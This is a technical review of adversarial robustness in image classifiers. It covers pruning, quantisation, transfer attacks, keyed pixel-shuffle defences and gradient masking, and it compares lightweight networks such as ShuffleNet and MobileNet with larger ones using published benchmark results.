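RobNet-large-v2 lost its lead over WideResNet-28-10 when Huang, Lu and colleagues retrained both with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against consistent predictions on slightly altered ones. Under AutoAttack, RobNet's accuracy was 47.48% and WideResNet's was 51.66%. WideResNet also led under 20-step PGD (55.90% to 52.79%), the attack under which Guo and colleagues had found RobNet ahead by more than three points. AutoAttack's greater strength therefore doesn't explain the reversal, and the training method is the likelier cause. Huang, Lu and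 colleagues didn't retest the smaller RobNets, which may keep their lead when trained with TRADES.

### Size and training on the RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench's public leaderboards rank defended networks mainly by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. On December 20, 2022, the smallest RobustResNet was seventh on the CIFAR-10 list, with a robust accuracy of 63.70%. The six entries above it were all WideResNets with roughly 250 million more parameters. A few weeks later, the largest RobArch took first place on the ImageNet list, slightly ahead of XCiT-L12, a transformer of the same size with a robust accuracy of 47.60%. Smaller versions of both designs scored lower.

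These rankings reflect differences in training as well as in the networks. With basic TRADES training, the smallest RobustResNet scored 54.42%. Longer training, weight averaging and stronger data augmentation raised this to 59.39%, and a version trained with 500,000 extra images reached 63.70%. Better training and more data added about nine points without enlarging the network. That is nearly five times the gain from increasing its size from 19 to 147 million parameters under basic training.

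## Shrinking a trained network

Removing parameters from a trained network usually does not make it more robust. On CIFAR-10, pruning 90% of an adversarially trained network's weights can reduce its robust accuracy by only two or three points, but heavier pruning reduces it much more. Reports that pruning improves robustness come mainly from tests of undefended networks under weak attacks. Most direct comparisons find that a compressed large network is more robust than a lightweight network trained from scratch, which suggests that capacity matters more during training than afterwards.

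### What compression holds constant

Networks with different designs, such as ShuffleNet and ResNet-152, differ in more than parameter count. Compressing a trained network produces a smaller copy with the same design, training set and starting point, so comparing the copy with the original comes closer to isolating the effect of parameter count.

Some differences remain. Engineers usually fine-tune the copy, which gives it extra training and changes the surviving weights. They also choose which weights to remove, so the surviving weights are not a random sample of the original ones. And the copy had all the original parameters during its initial training, unlike a lightweight network, which is small from the start.

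There are three common methods:

- Pruning sets the least important weights to zero. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in a layer, while structured pruning removes whole filters or channels, which speeds up the network on ordinary hardware.
- Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits, such as 8 instead of 32. The parameter count stays the same.
- Factorisation replaces a weight matrix with a product of thinner ones. A 256 × 256 matrix has 65,536 weights, but the product of a 256 × 32 matrix and a 32 × 256 matrix has only 16,384.

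### Early studies of sparsity and transfer

In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018), Guo, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest weights from undefended networks and retrained them. They used two small networks on MNIST, and a VGG-like network and ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. Robustness rose with moderate pruning and fell once the networks became too sparse. Robustness could start to fall before clean accuracy did, so an engineer who checks only clean accuracy may prune too far.

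They also tested two extremely sparse MNIST networks from an earlier study that two of them co-wrote. The DeepFool attack searches for the smallest ℓ2 change by stepping towards the nearest class boundary.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy under FGSM | Average change found by DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | None | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | None | 78.9% | 2.72 |
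| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

The pruned LeNet-5 was less robust to both FGSM and DeepFool. The pruned LeNet-300-100 was more robust to FGSM but less robust to DeepFool.

To explain the gains from moderate pruning, Guo, Zhang and colleagues proved that an upper bound on a network's expected Lipschitz constant falls as more of its weights become zero. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (2020) makes a similar argument. Their proof assumes that the zeros fall at random and the other weights stay the same, but retraining can enlarge the remaining weights and cancel the benefit.

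In *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2020), Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues studied whether adversarial examples transfer between a network and its compressed copies. They pruned and quantised LeNet-5 and CifarNet, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 1.3 million parameters. They attacked each copy directly, then tested whether examples made on the original fooled the copies, and vice versa.

Adversarial examples transferred in both directions between the original network and moderately pruned copies. Examples made on the original were slightly less effective against copies pruned as far as possible without losing accuracy. Examples made on extremely sparse copies failed against the original, but those copies had lost much of their clean accuracy.

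Quantisation made almost no difference above 8 bits. At 4 bits, most attacks became slightly less effective. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the clipping of large weights and activations, though gradient masking could also contribute. An attacker who buys a device with a compressed classifier can therefore use it to prepare attacks on the original network and on other products derived from that network.

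### Compressed networks against compact ones

Wijayanto, Choong and colleagues at the Tokyo Institute of Technology compared compressed versions of AlexNet with two lightweight networks, SqueezeNet and the first MobileNet. They published the experiment in *Robustness of Compressed Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) and again in *Towards Robust Compressed Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). Both papers report the same robustness figures, so they count as one piece of evidence.

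The two compression methods, Deep Compression and INQ, both prune and quantise. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet under white-box attack. BIM is an iterated form of FGSM.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Size (MB) | Clean | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61 | 240 | 57.2% | 29.1% | 24.9% |
| AlexNet, Deep Compression | 6.7 | 6.9 | 56.2% | 26.8% | 25.8% |
| AlexNet, INQ | 6.7 | 2.7 | 57.4% | 24.6% | 28.8% |
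| SqueezeNet | 1.2 | 4.8 | 57.5% | 21.8% | 29.8% |
| MobileNet V1 | 4.2 | 68 | 70.5% | 16.0% | 0.2% |

Wijayanto and colleagues conclude that all the small networks are vulnerable and that compressed networks are more robust than compact ones. The FGSM results support this. SqueezeNet has about the same clean accuracy as the two compressed AlexNets but scored lower under FGSM. It also scored lower than both on FGSM examples made on each of the six source networks, although in one case by only 0.04 points.

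Under BIM, however, SqueezeNet did better than both compressed AlexNets. That result is suspect because BIM should do at least as much damage as FGSM, yet SqueezeNet's accuracy was eight points higher under BIM than under FGSM. The attack was probably badly tuned for some of the networks. MobileNet's collapse under BIM is more convincing, since a successful attack is direct evidence of vulnerability.

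An adversarially trained comparison gives compression a clearer lead. Gui, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Trained Model Compression*, compressed a ResNet with 21 million parameters during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They wrote each layer's weight matrix as

*W* = *UV* + *C*,

which combines factorisation (the product *UV*) with a correction *C*. After each training step they kept only the *k* largest entries across all the matrices and set the rest to zero. They also trained ShuffleNets and MobileNets of several widths with PGD. These are some of the results:

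| Network | Non-zero parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed ResNet | 2.13 million | 92.2% | 75.5% |
| MobileNet V2 | 4.38 million | 91.3% | 74.1% |
| ShuffleNet V2 | 5.30 million | 90.0% | 72.9% |
| ShuffleNet V1 | 3.30 million | 88.1% | 68.0% |
| Compressed ResNet | 0.21 million | 90.6% | 70.9% |
| ShuffleNet V1 | 0.22 million | 85.2% | 63.4% |
| MobileNet V1 | 0.21 million | 79.8% | 57.9% |

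The compressed ResNet was 7.5 points more robust than ShuffleNet V1 and 13 points more robust than MobileNet V1 when each had about 210,000 parameters. Narrower versions were less robust in all four lightweight families. For example, ShuffleNet V1's robustness fell from 68.0% at its widest to 58.6% with 58,000 parameters.

The accuracies under attack are too high to take literally. The attack had a budget of 0.06, or about 15/255, but took only three steps. Against the larger compressed ResNet, single-step FGSM at the same budget was slightly more effective than the three-step attack, reducing accuracy to 73.9%. Madry and colleagues' wide network was only 45.8% accurate under PGD at about half this budget. A stronger attack would lower all the scores and could change their order, so these figures aren't a reliable measure of ShuffleNet's robust accuracy.

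Gui and colleagues also warn that naive pruning can greatly reduce robustness. But their naively pruned networks, unlike all the networks that did better, had no adversarial training, which probably explains much of the gap. The 2023 review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* reports that several studies concluded that compression can maintain robustness if the method takes robustness into account.

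### Replacing dense layers with cheaper ones

*Generalized Depthwise-Separable Convolutions for Adversarially Robust and Efficient Neural Networks* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2021) replaces the dense convolutions of adversarially trained networks with layers that need less computation and give almost the same outputs. The method needs no retraining, so any change in robustness comes from the replacement.

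MobileNet's depthwise-separable convolution pairs a depthwise convolution, which applies one 3×3 filter to each input channel, with a 1×1 convolution. The generalised version can apply several 3×3 filters to the same channel.

In a dense 3×3 layer, the weights applied to input channel *c* form a matrix *W*_c with one row for each output channel and nine columns, one for each position in the filter. If the channel has one depthwise filter, every output must use a multiple of the same nine numbers, so the matrix has rank one. With *g* filters, its rank can be as high as *g*. The rank can't exceed nine because the matrix has nine columns, so nine filters per channel can reproduce any dense 3×3 layer exactly, and fewer can approximate it.

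The best approximation comes from the singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into rank-one pieces from largest to smallest:

*W*_c = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each *v* becomes a 3×3 depthwise filter, and each σ*u* supplies the 1×1 weights that send its result to the outputs. The algorithm removes the least important pieces until the error in the layer reaches a chosen limit. It measures this error as

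√(Σ α_c ‖*W*_c − *Ŵ*_c‖²),

where *Ŵ*_c is the approximation and ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries. The factor α_c estimates how easily an error in that channel would change the network's prediction. Dbouk and Shanbhag compute it from a small batch of training images.

With *C* input channels, *M* output channels and *G* depthwise filters in total, the number of multiplications at each position changes from 9*CM* to *G*(9 + *M*). For 256 input and 256 output channels, the dense layer needs 589,824 multiplications. Three filters per channel reduce this to 203,520, about a third. Nine per channel would need 610,560, slightly more than the dense layer.

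Dbouk and Shanbhag tested the converted networks on CIFAR-10 with 100-step PGD at 8/255. They measured speed in images per second on an NVIDIA Jetson Xavier, a small computer for robots and similar devices.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Size (MB) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.41% | 51.55% | 42.6 | 28 |
| ResNet-18, converted | 81.17% | 50.98% | 29.1 | 104 |
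| VGG-16 | 77.49% | 48.92% | 56.2 | 36 |
| VGG-16, converted | 77.17% | 49.56% | 28.7 | 129 |
| MobileNet V1 | 79.92% | 49.08% | 12.3 | 125 |
| MobileNet V2 | 79.59% | 48.55% | 8.5 | 70 |
| ResNet-18, depthwise-separable from the start | 80.12% | 48.52% | 5.5 | 120 |

The converted ResNet-18 ran almost four times as fast and lost only 0.6 points of robust accuracy. A converted WideResNet had a similar speedup (65 images per second against 17) and lost 0.1 points. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 ran only about a quarter faster after conversion, and its robust accuracy at 4/255 fell from 31.94% to 30.22%.

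The last row of the table is directly relevant to lightweight design. Dbouk and Shanbhag built ResNet-18 with ordinary depthwise-separable convolutions and adversarially trained it from scratch. This version was about an eighth the size of the standard one, and its robust accuracy was three points lower. The converted ResNet-18 beat this version by 2.5 points and MobileNet V1 by 1.9, but it uses more than twice as much memory as MobileNet V1. The conversion mainly saves computation, so it shows that a network can be robust with layers that need less computation, but not that it can be robust with very few parameters.

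### How much pruning a robust network can take

Dbouk and Shanbhag also measured networks pruned with HYDRA, a method that chooses which weights to remove as part of adversarial training. The tests used PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Network and dataset | Weights removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | None | 85.35% | 57.23% |
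| | 90% | 83.69% | 55.20% |
| | 95% | 82.68% | 54.18% |
| | 99% | 75.62% | 47.21% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | None | 82.72% | 51.93% |
| | 90% | 80.54% | 49.44% |
| | 95% | 78.91% | 48.74% |
| | 99% | 73.16% | 41.74% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | None | 60.25% | 31.94% |
| | 95% | 44.60% | 19.53% |
| | 99% | 27.68% | 11.32% |

These are among the clearest results on parameter count, because each series starts from one robust network. Robust accuracy fell at every step. The loss was small on CIFAR-10 up to 95% pruning but severe on ImageNet, a harder task. Lower clean accuracy doesn't fully explain the loss, because the share of clean accuracy that ResNet-50 kept under attack also fell, from 53% to 44% and then 41%.

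The WideResNet with 95% of its weights removed takes up 1.1 MB and scored 54.18%, compared with 48.55% for the 8.5 MB MobileNet V2. However, the two had different adversarial training. The unpruned WideResNet scored 57.23% with HYDRA's training and 51.80% with the training that Dbouk and Shanbhag used for MobileNet, a gap almost as large as the pruned network's lead. The pruned WideResNet may therefore be only about as robust as MobileNet V2, though much smaller.

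Removing whole channels can harm robustness more than removing scattered weights. Dbouk and Shanbhag removed a quarter of ResNet-18's channels with a structured method called ADMM. Clean accuracy rose from 80.65% to 81.61%, but robust accuracy fell from 47.05% to 42.67%. Removing three-quarters gave a similar robust accuracy, 43.23%, and lowered clean accuracy to 74.62%.

### Pruning into groups

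Pruning can also turn a dense convolution into a group convolution. In *One Less Reason for Filter-Pruning* (2023), Zhong, You and colleagues divided each layer's filters into equal-sized groups and removed the weights for the same input channels from every filter in a group. In a layer with six input channels and six filters, for example, one pair of filters might keep channels 2, 4 and 6 while another keeps 3, 5 and 6. Reordering the channels then gives a compact group convolution. Unlike in ShuffleNet, two groups can use the same input channel, and the trained weights determine which channels each group uses.

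Their method favours smooth kernels, which are small filters whose neighbouring weights have similar magnitudes. Earlier work had linked rough kernels to a reliance on fine detail in images, which a small perturbation can alter. Zhong and colleagues found signs that ordinary pruning increases this reliance. When they removed everything but the fine detail from CIFAR-10 images, an unpruned ResNet-56 classified 50.8% correctly, while three pruned versions classified 55.5% to 57.5% correctly.

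The table shows some of their results for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10. None of these networks had adversarial training. The figures for each pruned network come from the version with the highest clean accuracy.

| Method | Parameters (millions) | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.853 | 93.24% | 39.64% | 42.58% |
| Grouped, favouring smooth kernels | 0.482 | 94.08% | 42.60% | 43.85% |
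| Grouped, without the smoothness rule (TMI-GKP) | 0.482 | 93.95% | 42.18% | 43.46% |
| Whole filters removed (FPGM) | 0.482 | 93.60% | 43.20% | 43.55% |
| Whole filters removed (HRank) | 0.584 | 92.27% | 19.11% | 32.51% |

The grouped network was slightly more robust than the unpruned one, but the experiment doesn't show that grouping was responsible. FPGM, which creates no groups, did about as well with the same number of parameters. The large gap between FPGM and HRank suggests that which weights are removed matters more than whether the pruned network has groups.

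The PGD attack was also too weak to show that any of these networks is robust. It took three steps of 2/255, so starting from the original image it could change a pixel value by at most 6/255, although 8/255 was permitted. On ImageNet, the smooth grouped version of ResNet-50 scored higher than the unpruned network under PGD when pruning started from one set of weights (8.08% against 6.66%) and lower when it started from another (7.85% against 9.27%). Differences of this size are not good evidence for or against grouping.

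### Why compressible networks can be fragile

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, explain how a network that is easy to compress can also be easy to attack. If a few of a layer's filters or singular values are much larger than the rest, an engineer can compress the layer by discarding the small ones. But the large ones magnify changes in particular directions, and an attacker can aim a perturbation along those directions.

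For a layer with an *h* × *h* weight matrix *W*, they prove that

‖*W*‖₂ ≤ [(1 − τ)/(1 − β)] · (√*h*/*k*) · ‖*W*‖_F.

The left side is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a perturbation. On the right, *k* is the number of dominant singular values, τ is the share of the sum of all singular values that comes from the others, and β is the relative gap between the largest and smallest of the *k*. The Frobenius norm ‖*W*‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures the layer's overall scale.

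Two 4 × 4 matrices can have the same Frobenius norm of 2 but amplify perturbations by different amounts. A matrix with singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) never lengthens a perturbation, and the bound of 1 is exact. One with singular values (2, 0, 0, 0) doubles a perturbation along one direction, but the bound gives 4, which is twice the true value.

Multiplying these bounds over all the layers, with a correction for how well the strong directions of neighbouring layers line up, gives an upper bound *L* on the Lipschitz constant of the network up to its final layer. For a two-class network with the usual logistic loss and an ℓ2 budget of ε, the main result is then

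average loss under attack ≤ average clean loss + ε · *L* · ‖*v*‖₂,

where *v* is the list of weights in the final layer. A similar result covers ℓ∞ attacks and layers in which a few filters dominate.

An upper bound can't prove that compressible networks are less robust, so Barsbey and colleagues tested the prediction. They made networks more compressible during training, by penalising the size of whole filters or by building layers from thin factors. They usually attacked the networks before removing anything. Robustness fell as compressibility rose in fully connected networks, ResNet-18 and transformers, and adversarial training did not remove the effect. In a small network on MNIST, the perturbations lined up more closely with the dominant directions as compressibility increased, as the explanation predicts.

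This analysis doesn't contradict the theorem by Guo, Zhang and colleagues, because the two make different assumptions about the surviving weights. In the theorem, those weights stay unchanged, so pruning lowers the layer's overall scale. Barsbey and colleagues compare layers of the same overall scale, so concentrating that scale in fewer directions makes those directions stronger. Dbouk and Shanbhag's conversion is closer to the first case because it removes weak pieces without enlarging the strong ones. This cannot raise the spectral norm of the layer's weight matrix, which may help explain why the network stayed robust.

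The analysis also provides little evidence about how parameter count alone affects robustness. SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet have few parameters, but a handful of large filters need not dominate the rest. Barsbey and colleagues did not test either network.

They propose ways to train for compression and robustness together. One penalises differences in size among a layer's largest filters, so that no single filter dominates. Another penalises strong alignment between neighbouring layers. When pruning, they let the number of filters removed vary from layer to layer, so that each layer loses a similar share of its total filter size. These changes improved both clean and robust accuracy after pruning. By contrast, Barsbey and colleagues report that recent benchmarks found only marginal benefits from specialised adversarial pruning methods over removing the smallest weights.

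They recommend combining moderate pruning with quantisation or distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a larger one, instead of relying on heavy pruning alone. In their own test on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a version trained to be compressible withstood heavy pruning better than the ordinary version. But it did not match the robust accuracy of the unpruned ordinary network at any level of pruning.

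## Networks that look robust because the attacker knew too little

A network can survive an attack because it is robust or because the attacker knew too little to attack it properly. In the second case, the protection ends once the attacker learns how the network works. Transfer attacks, secret shuffles and misleading gradients have all made fragile networks look robust. ShuffleNet's channel shuffle doesn't offer even this temporary protection, because its order is public and gradients pass through it.

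### What the attacker may know

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* applies this principle to classifiers and advises testers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. Security through obscurity fails as soon as someone discovers or leaks the design.

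A network that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, because an attacker with the weights can do anything that an attacker without them can do. Withstanding every black-box attack doesn't guarantee that a network will withstand white-box attacks.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the defender can still keep a small secret. The guidelines require that the defender can easily replace the secret if it leaks, and that an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. New random numbers drawn for each image can meet both conditions. A single random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

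A lightweight network's weights are a poor secret by this standard, because replacing them requires retraining the network, and a company that puts the network on a phone or a drone gives every buyer a copy. Anyone can download the standard versions of SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet.

### What a transfer attack measures

The result of a transfer attack depends on how fragile the target is and on how closely it resembles the source, the network on which the attacker made the examples. To see this, suppose that the loss of each network is nearly linear around an image, with gradient *s* for the source and *t* for the target. An FGSM attack on the source moves each number in the image by ε in the direction of *s*. This raises the target's loss by about

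ε · Σ *t*ᵢ · sign(*s*ᵢ) = ε · ‖*t*‖₁ · (2*a* − 1).

Here ‖*t*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *t*, and *a* is the share of that sum from entries where the two gradients have the same sign. A white-box FGSM attack would raise the loss by ε‖*t*‖₁, so ‖*t*‖₁ measures how fragile the target is. The factor 2*a* − 1 measures how similar the target is to the source.

Suppose one target has ‖*t*‖₁ = 10 and matches the source's signs on 60% of that sum, while another has ‖*t*‖₁ = 4 and matches them on 90%. The transferred attack raises their losses by 2ε and 3.2ε, respectively. The first target looks more robust, although a direct attack would raise its loss by 10ε and the second target's by only 4ε.

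In El Khayati and colleagues' tests on Arabic handwriting, MobileNetV3-Small may have looked robust because the attacker knew too little about it. It kept 85.21% accuracy on PGD examples transferred from EfficientNet but only 0.02% under Pixle, which queried MobileNetV3-Small itself. The two attacks changed the images in different ways, so the gap doesn't just reflect how different the two networks are, but the higher figure clearly doesn't measure robustness in general.

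Tang and colleagues sorted most of their ImageNet networks into three groups: common convolutional networks such as ResNet, lightweight ones (ShuffleNet V2, MobileNet V2 and MobileNetV3), and networks without convolutions. They made FGSM examples on each network and tried them on the others. Networks usually resisted examples from other groups better than those from their own.

A tester who attacked ShuffleNet V2 only with examples made on a ResNet would therefore overestimate ShuffleNet's robustness. Testing the ResNet only with examples made on ShuffleNet V2 would overestimate its robustness too, so the result doesn't show that either lightweight or larger networks are more robust.

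### Face recognition

*RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for face recognition, seems to report the opposite. It tests 15 undefended networks that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Each network turns a photograph into a list of numbers and accepts two photographs as a match if their lists are close enough. A dodging attack alters a photograph so that the network no longer matches it to the right person, while an impersonation attack makes the network match it to someone else.

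Yang and colleagues generated adversarial examples on each network in turn and used them to attack the others. MobileNet, ShuffleNet and the other lightweight networks were easy to fool. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be because many networks, including these, derive from the residual unit. But the original MobileNet has no residual connections, so this explanation can't cover every case.

The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Tang and colleagues compared attacks from different sources on the same target, while Yang and colleagues compared different targets. In this invented example, both findings hold:

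| Source of the examples | Success against a ShuffleNet | Success against a ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet | 50% | 70% |
| A MobileNet | 80% | 30% |
| Average | 65% | 50% |

Tang and colleagues found that each target resists examples from the other group better than examples from its own. Yang and colleagues found that the ShuffleNet is also easier to fool on average. Tang and colleagues' transfer map used one-step FGSM, while Yang and colleagues ran their iterated attacks for 100 steps.

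Yang and colleagues' white-box tests are better evidence about network size. The table shows the seven networks they trained with the same loss function. The last two columns give the median size of the smallest successful change that the Carlini–Wagner attack found, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, in colour levels.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Dodging | Impersonation |
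|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFace | 1.20 | 99.5% | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| ShuffleNet V1 | 1.46 | 99.5% | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| ShuffleNet V2 | 1.83 | 99.2% | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| MobileNet V2 | 2.90 | 99.3% | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| MobileNet V1 | 3.75 | 99.4% | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50 | 40.29 | 99.7% | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| IResNet-50 | 43.57 | 99.7% | 0.85 | 0.55 |

Fooling either of the large networks took a bigger change than fooling any of the lightweight ones. Clean accuracy can't explain the gap, since it varies by no more than half a percentage point across the seven networks. Impersonation took a smaller change on ShuffleNet V1, which has both the grouped 1×1 convolutions and the channel shuffle, than on any of the other 14 networks in the study.

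Yang and colleagues conclude that lightweight networks are less robust in every setting, but their figures include exceptions. Dodging FaceNet and SphereFace, two networks with about 28 million parameters, took smaller changes (0.54 and 0.56) than dodging either ShuffleNet. These two networks used different loss functions and stricter thresholds for accepting a match. A stricter threshold should make dodging easier and impersonation harder, and both networks did resist impersonation better than the ShuffleNets (0.61 and 0.50).

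### Public shuffles and secret ones

ShuffleNet's public reordering of channels is easy to confuse with defences that shuffle an image's pixels using a secret key.

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed a defence of this kind. The key determines a random reordering of the pixels, and the classifier trains and runs only on reordered images. Following Kerckhoffs, they assumed the attacker knows the design and training data and can see the classifier's answers, but doesn't know the key. They also assumed the attacker can't train a "bypass" system to estimate the key accurately. They reported good results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images.

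Reordering a whole image destroys the local patterns that a convolutional network relies on. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* therefore shuffles colour values only within small blocks, with the same order in every block. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 94.08% with blocks of 2×2 pixels, 91.55% with 4×4 and 73.51% with 16×16. The 48 colour values in a 4×4 block can be ordered in 48! ways, or about 10⁶¹.

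With 4×4 blocks, the classifier kept 89.66% accuracy under a PGD attack at 8/255 in which the attacker included the shuffle but had to guess the key. The paper lists 46% for an adversarially trained network at the same perturbation limit. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) added two other ways of scrambling the blocks. The best version scored 92.30% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 91.48% under PGD. On ImageNet, it scored 72.18% on clean images and 71.43% under PGD.

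A drop of less than two points under attack is suspiciously small for a network without adversarial training. Such a test mainly measures how hard the key is to guess, because an attacker with the wrong key computes gradients for the wrong arrangement of pixels, and the resulting changes may do little more than random noise.

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, showed that the attacker doesn't need to guess the key. Their own CIFAR-10 classifier, trained with the 4×4 block shuffle, reached 97.03% accuracy on clean images. Their attacker knew the classifier's weights but not the key. The table gives accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for each source of adversarial examples. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the classifier got it right under all four attack methods, including AutoAttack.

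| Source of the examples | AutoAttack | All four methods |
|---|---|---|
| An undefended network | 85.78% | 60.65% |
| An adversarially trained network | 69.09% | 30.61% |
| A second adversarially trained network | 73.86% | 21.17% |
| The classifier with a learned stand-in for the shuffle | 0.18% | 0.00% |

For the last row, Rusu and colleagues trained a simple replacement for the secret step, keeping the classifier's weights fixed, until the two together could classify ordinary images. They then attacked this combination, and the resulting examples also fooled the real classifier. Taran and colleagues had assumed this kind of bypass was impossible.

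The classifier was equally fragile in every row, and only the attacker's method changed. The number of possible keys didn't matter either, because the attacker never searched for the right one. AprilPyone and Kiya's key also isn't easy to replace after a leak, because changing it means retraining the network.

Rusu and colleagues also designed their own keyed defence, which encodes each image in a more complicated way. Its accuracy was 92.77% on AutoAttack examples transferred from an undefended network, but fell to 35.32% under their strongest adaptive attacks. The stand-in version of the network had a robust accuracy of 0% under PGD, so they attribute the remaining 35% largely to the hidden encoding and do not claim the classifier is robust.

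### When gradients mislead the attack

Even an attacker who knows the network's full design and all its weights can fail because of gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies three ways a defence can cause it.

A defence can include a step, such as rounding, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere or doesn't exist. The attacker can run the step normally but compute gradients as if it were a similar smooth function. ShuffleNet's fixed shuffle contains no such step, but Gong and colleagues' variable shuffle does. A robustness test of the variable shuffle, or of a network quantised to run on a phone, would therefore need to use this method.

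A defence can also add randomness, so that the gradient differs each time the attacker computes it. If *t* is a random change to the image and *f* is the network's output, then

∇ E[*f*(*t*(*x*))] = E[∇ *f*(*t*(*x*))],

where E is the average over the random changes. The attacker can average many noisy gradients to find the direction that works best overall. The individual random choices can stay secret, as long as the attacker knows how the defence makes them.

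Finally, a defence can pass the image through so many successive computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows too large to use. The attacker can sometimes rewrite the problem to avoid those computations.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference that had reported results against white-box attacks, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partially, within the perturbation budgets the designers had chosen. Accuracy fell to 0% for a defence that randomly altered each ImageNet image before classification and for another that randomly switched off parts of a CIFAR-10 network.

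Adversarial training with PGD was the most robust defense, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031 (about 8/255). This supports relying on adversarially trained networks when comparing sizes. But training against single-step FGSM can also cause gradient masking, which may have happened with Peng and colleagues' ShuffleNet V2.

### Masked gradients in undefended networks

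Masking can also occur in networks with no defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. They attacked the classifiers with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, using 500 marked and 500 empty bubbles. The table shows how often the gradient was exactly zero at the first step for classifiers trained only on clear-cut bubbles.

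| Classifier | Parameters | Zero gradients, marked bubbles | Zero gradients, empty bubbles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 2,001 | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Three-layer convolutional network | 28,818 | 500 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| ResNet-20 | 568,033 | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |

The cause was rounding. For the usual loss, the gradient with respect to the class scores is *p* − *y*, where *p* lists the network's probabilities and *y* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. If the correct class's score is 110 higher than the other's, the other class has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸, which is below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore stores the probabilities as exactly 1 and 0, so *p* − *y* is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

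Mahmood and colleagues tested six classifiers on images of ballots. Standard attacks failed so badly that the convolutional networks still classified some images correctly when the attacker could change the image without limit. The researchers solved this problem with a loss that compares the raw scores instead of the probabilities. They also printed and scanned the attacked ballots. In this test, the linear classifier, the smallest of the six, was the most vulnerable, and the attack fooled it about 99% of the time.

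Before the correction, the test would have overstated ResNet-20's robustness more than the smaller network's, because ResNet-20's gradients vanished on twice as many images. Masking can therefore bias a comparison toward either the larger or the smaller network. The task probably matters more than size, since a network can become extremely confident when it only has to separate two obvious classes. When Mahmood and colleagues added ambiguous marks to the training images, the number of zero gradients fell from 1,000 to 179 for ResNet-20 but barely changed for the three-layer network.

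Medical tests with two classes could have the same problem, though Rodriguez and colleagues avoided this form of it by making the wrong class the target of their attacks.

### Checking a claim that a small network is robust

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack isn't working properly. All five have counterparts in the experiments on small or undefended networks:

| Warning sign | Example |
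|---|---|
| A one-step attack does more damage than an iterated one | Wijayanto and colleagues' SqueezeNet scored 21.8% under FGSM and 29.8% under BIM |
| A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one | Mukta and colleagues' transferred examples always worked, but their white-box attack sometimes failed |
| Unlimited changes don't fool the network every time | Mahmood and colleagues' convolutional networks, under standard attacks |
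| Random changes succeed where the attack fails | El Khayati and colleagues' SqueezeNet scored 84.13% under Pixle and 7.65% under random noise on one dataset |
| A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful | Mahmood and colleagues' VGG-16, at some budgets |

Each of these signs means that the measured robustness is too high or that the figures aren't comparable. None of them proves that the network has masked gradients, because a badly chosen step size or a programming error can produce the same pattern.

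Anyone who claims that a small network is more robust than a large one should first attack both directly, using each network's own structure and weights. Adversarial examples made on another network and transferred to the target are a useful extra check if the two networks are as similar as possible, such as two ShuffleNets. If the transferred examples work better than the direct attack, the direct attack is faulty.

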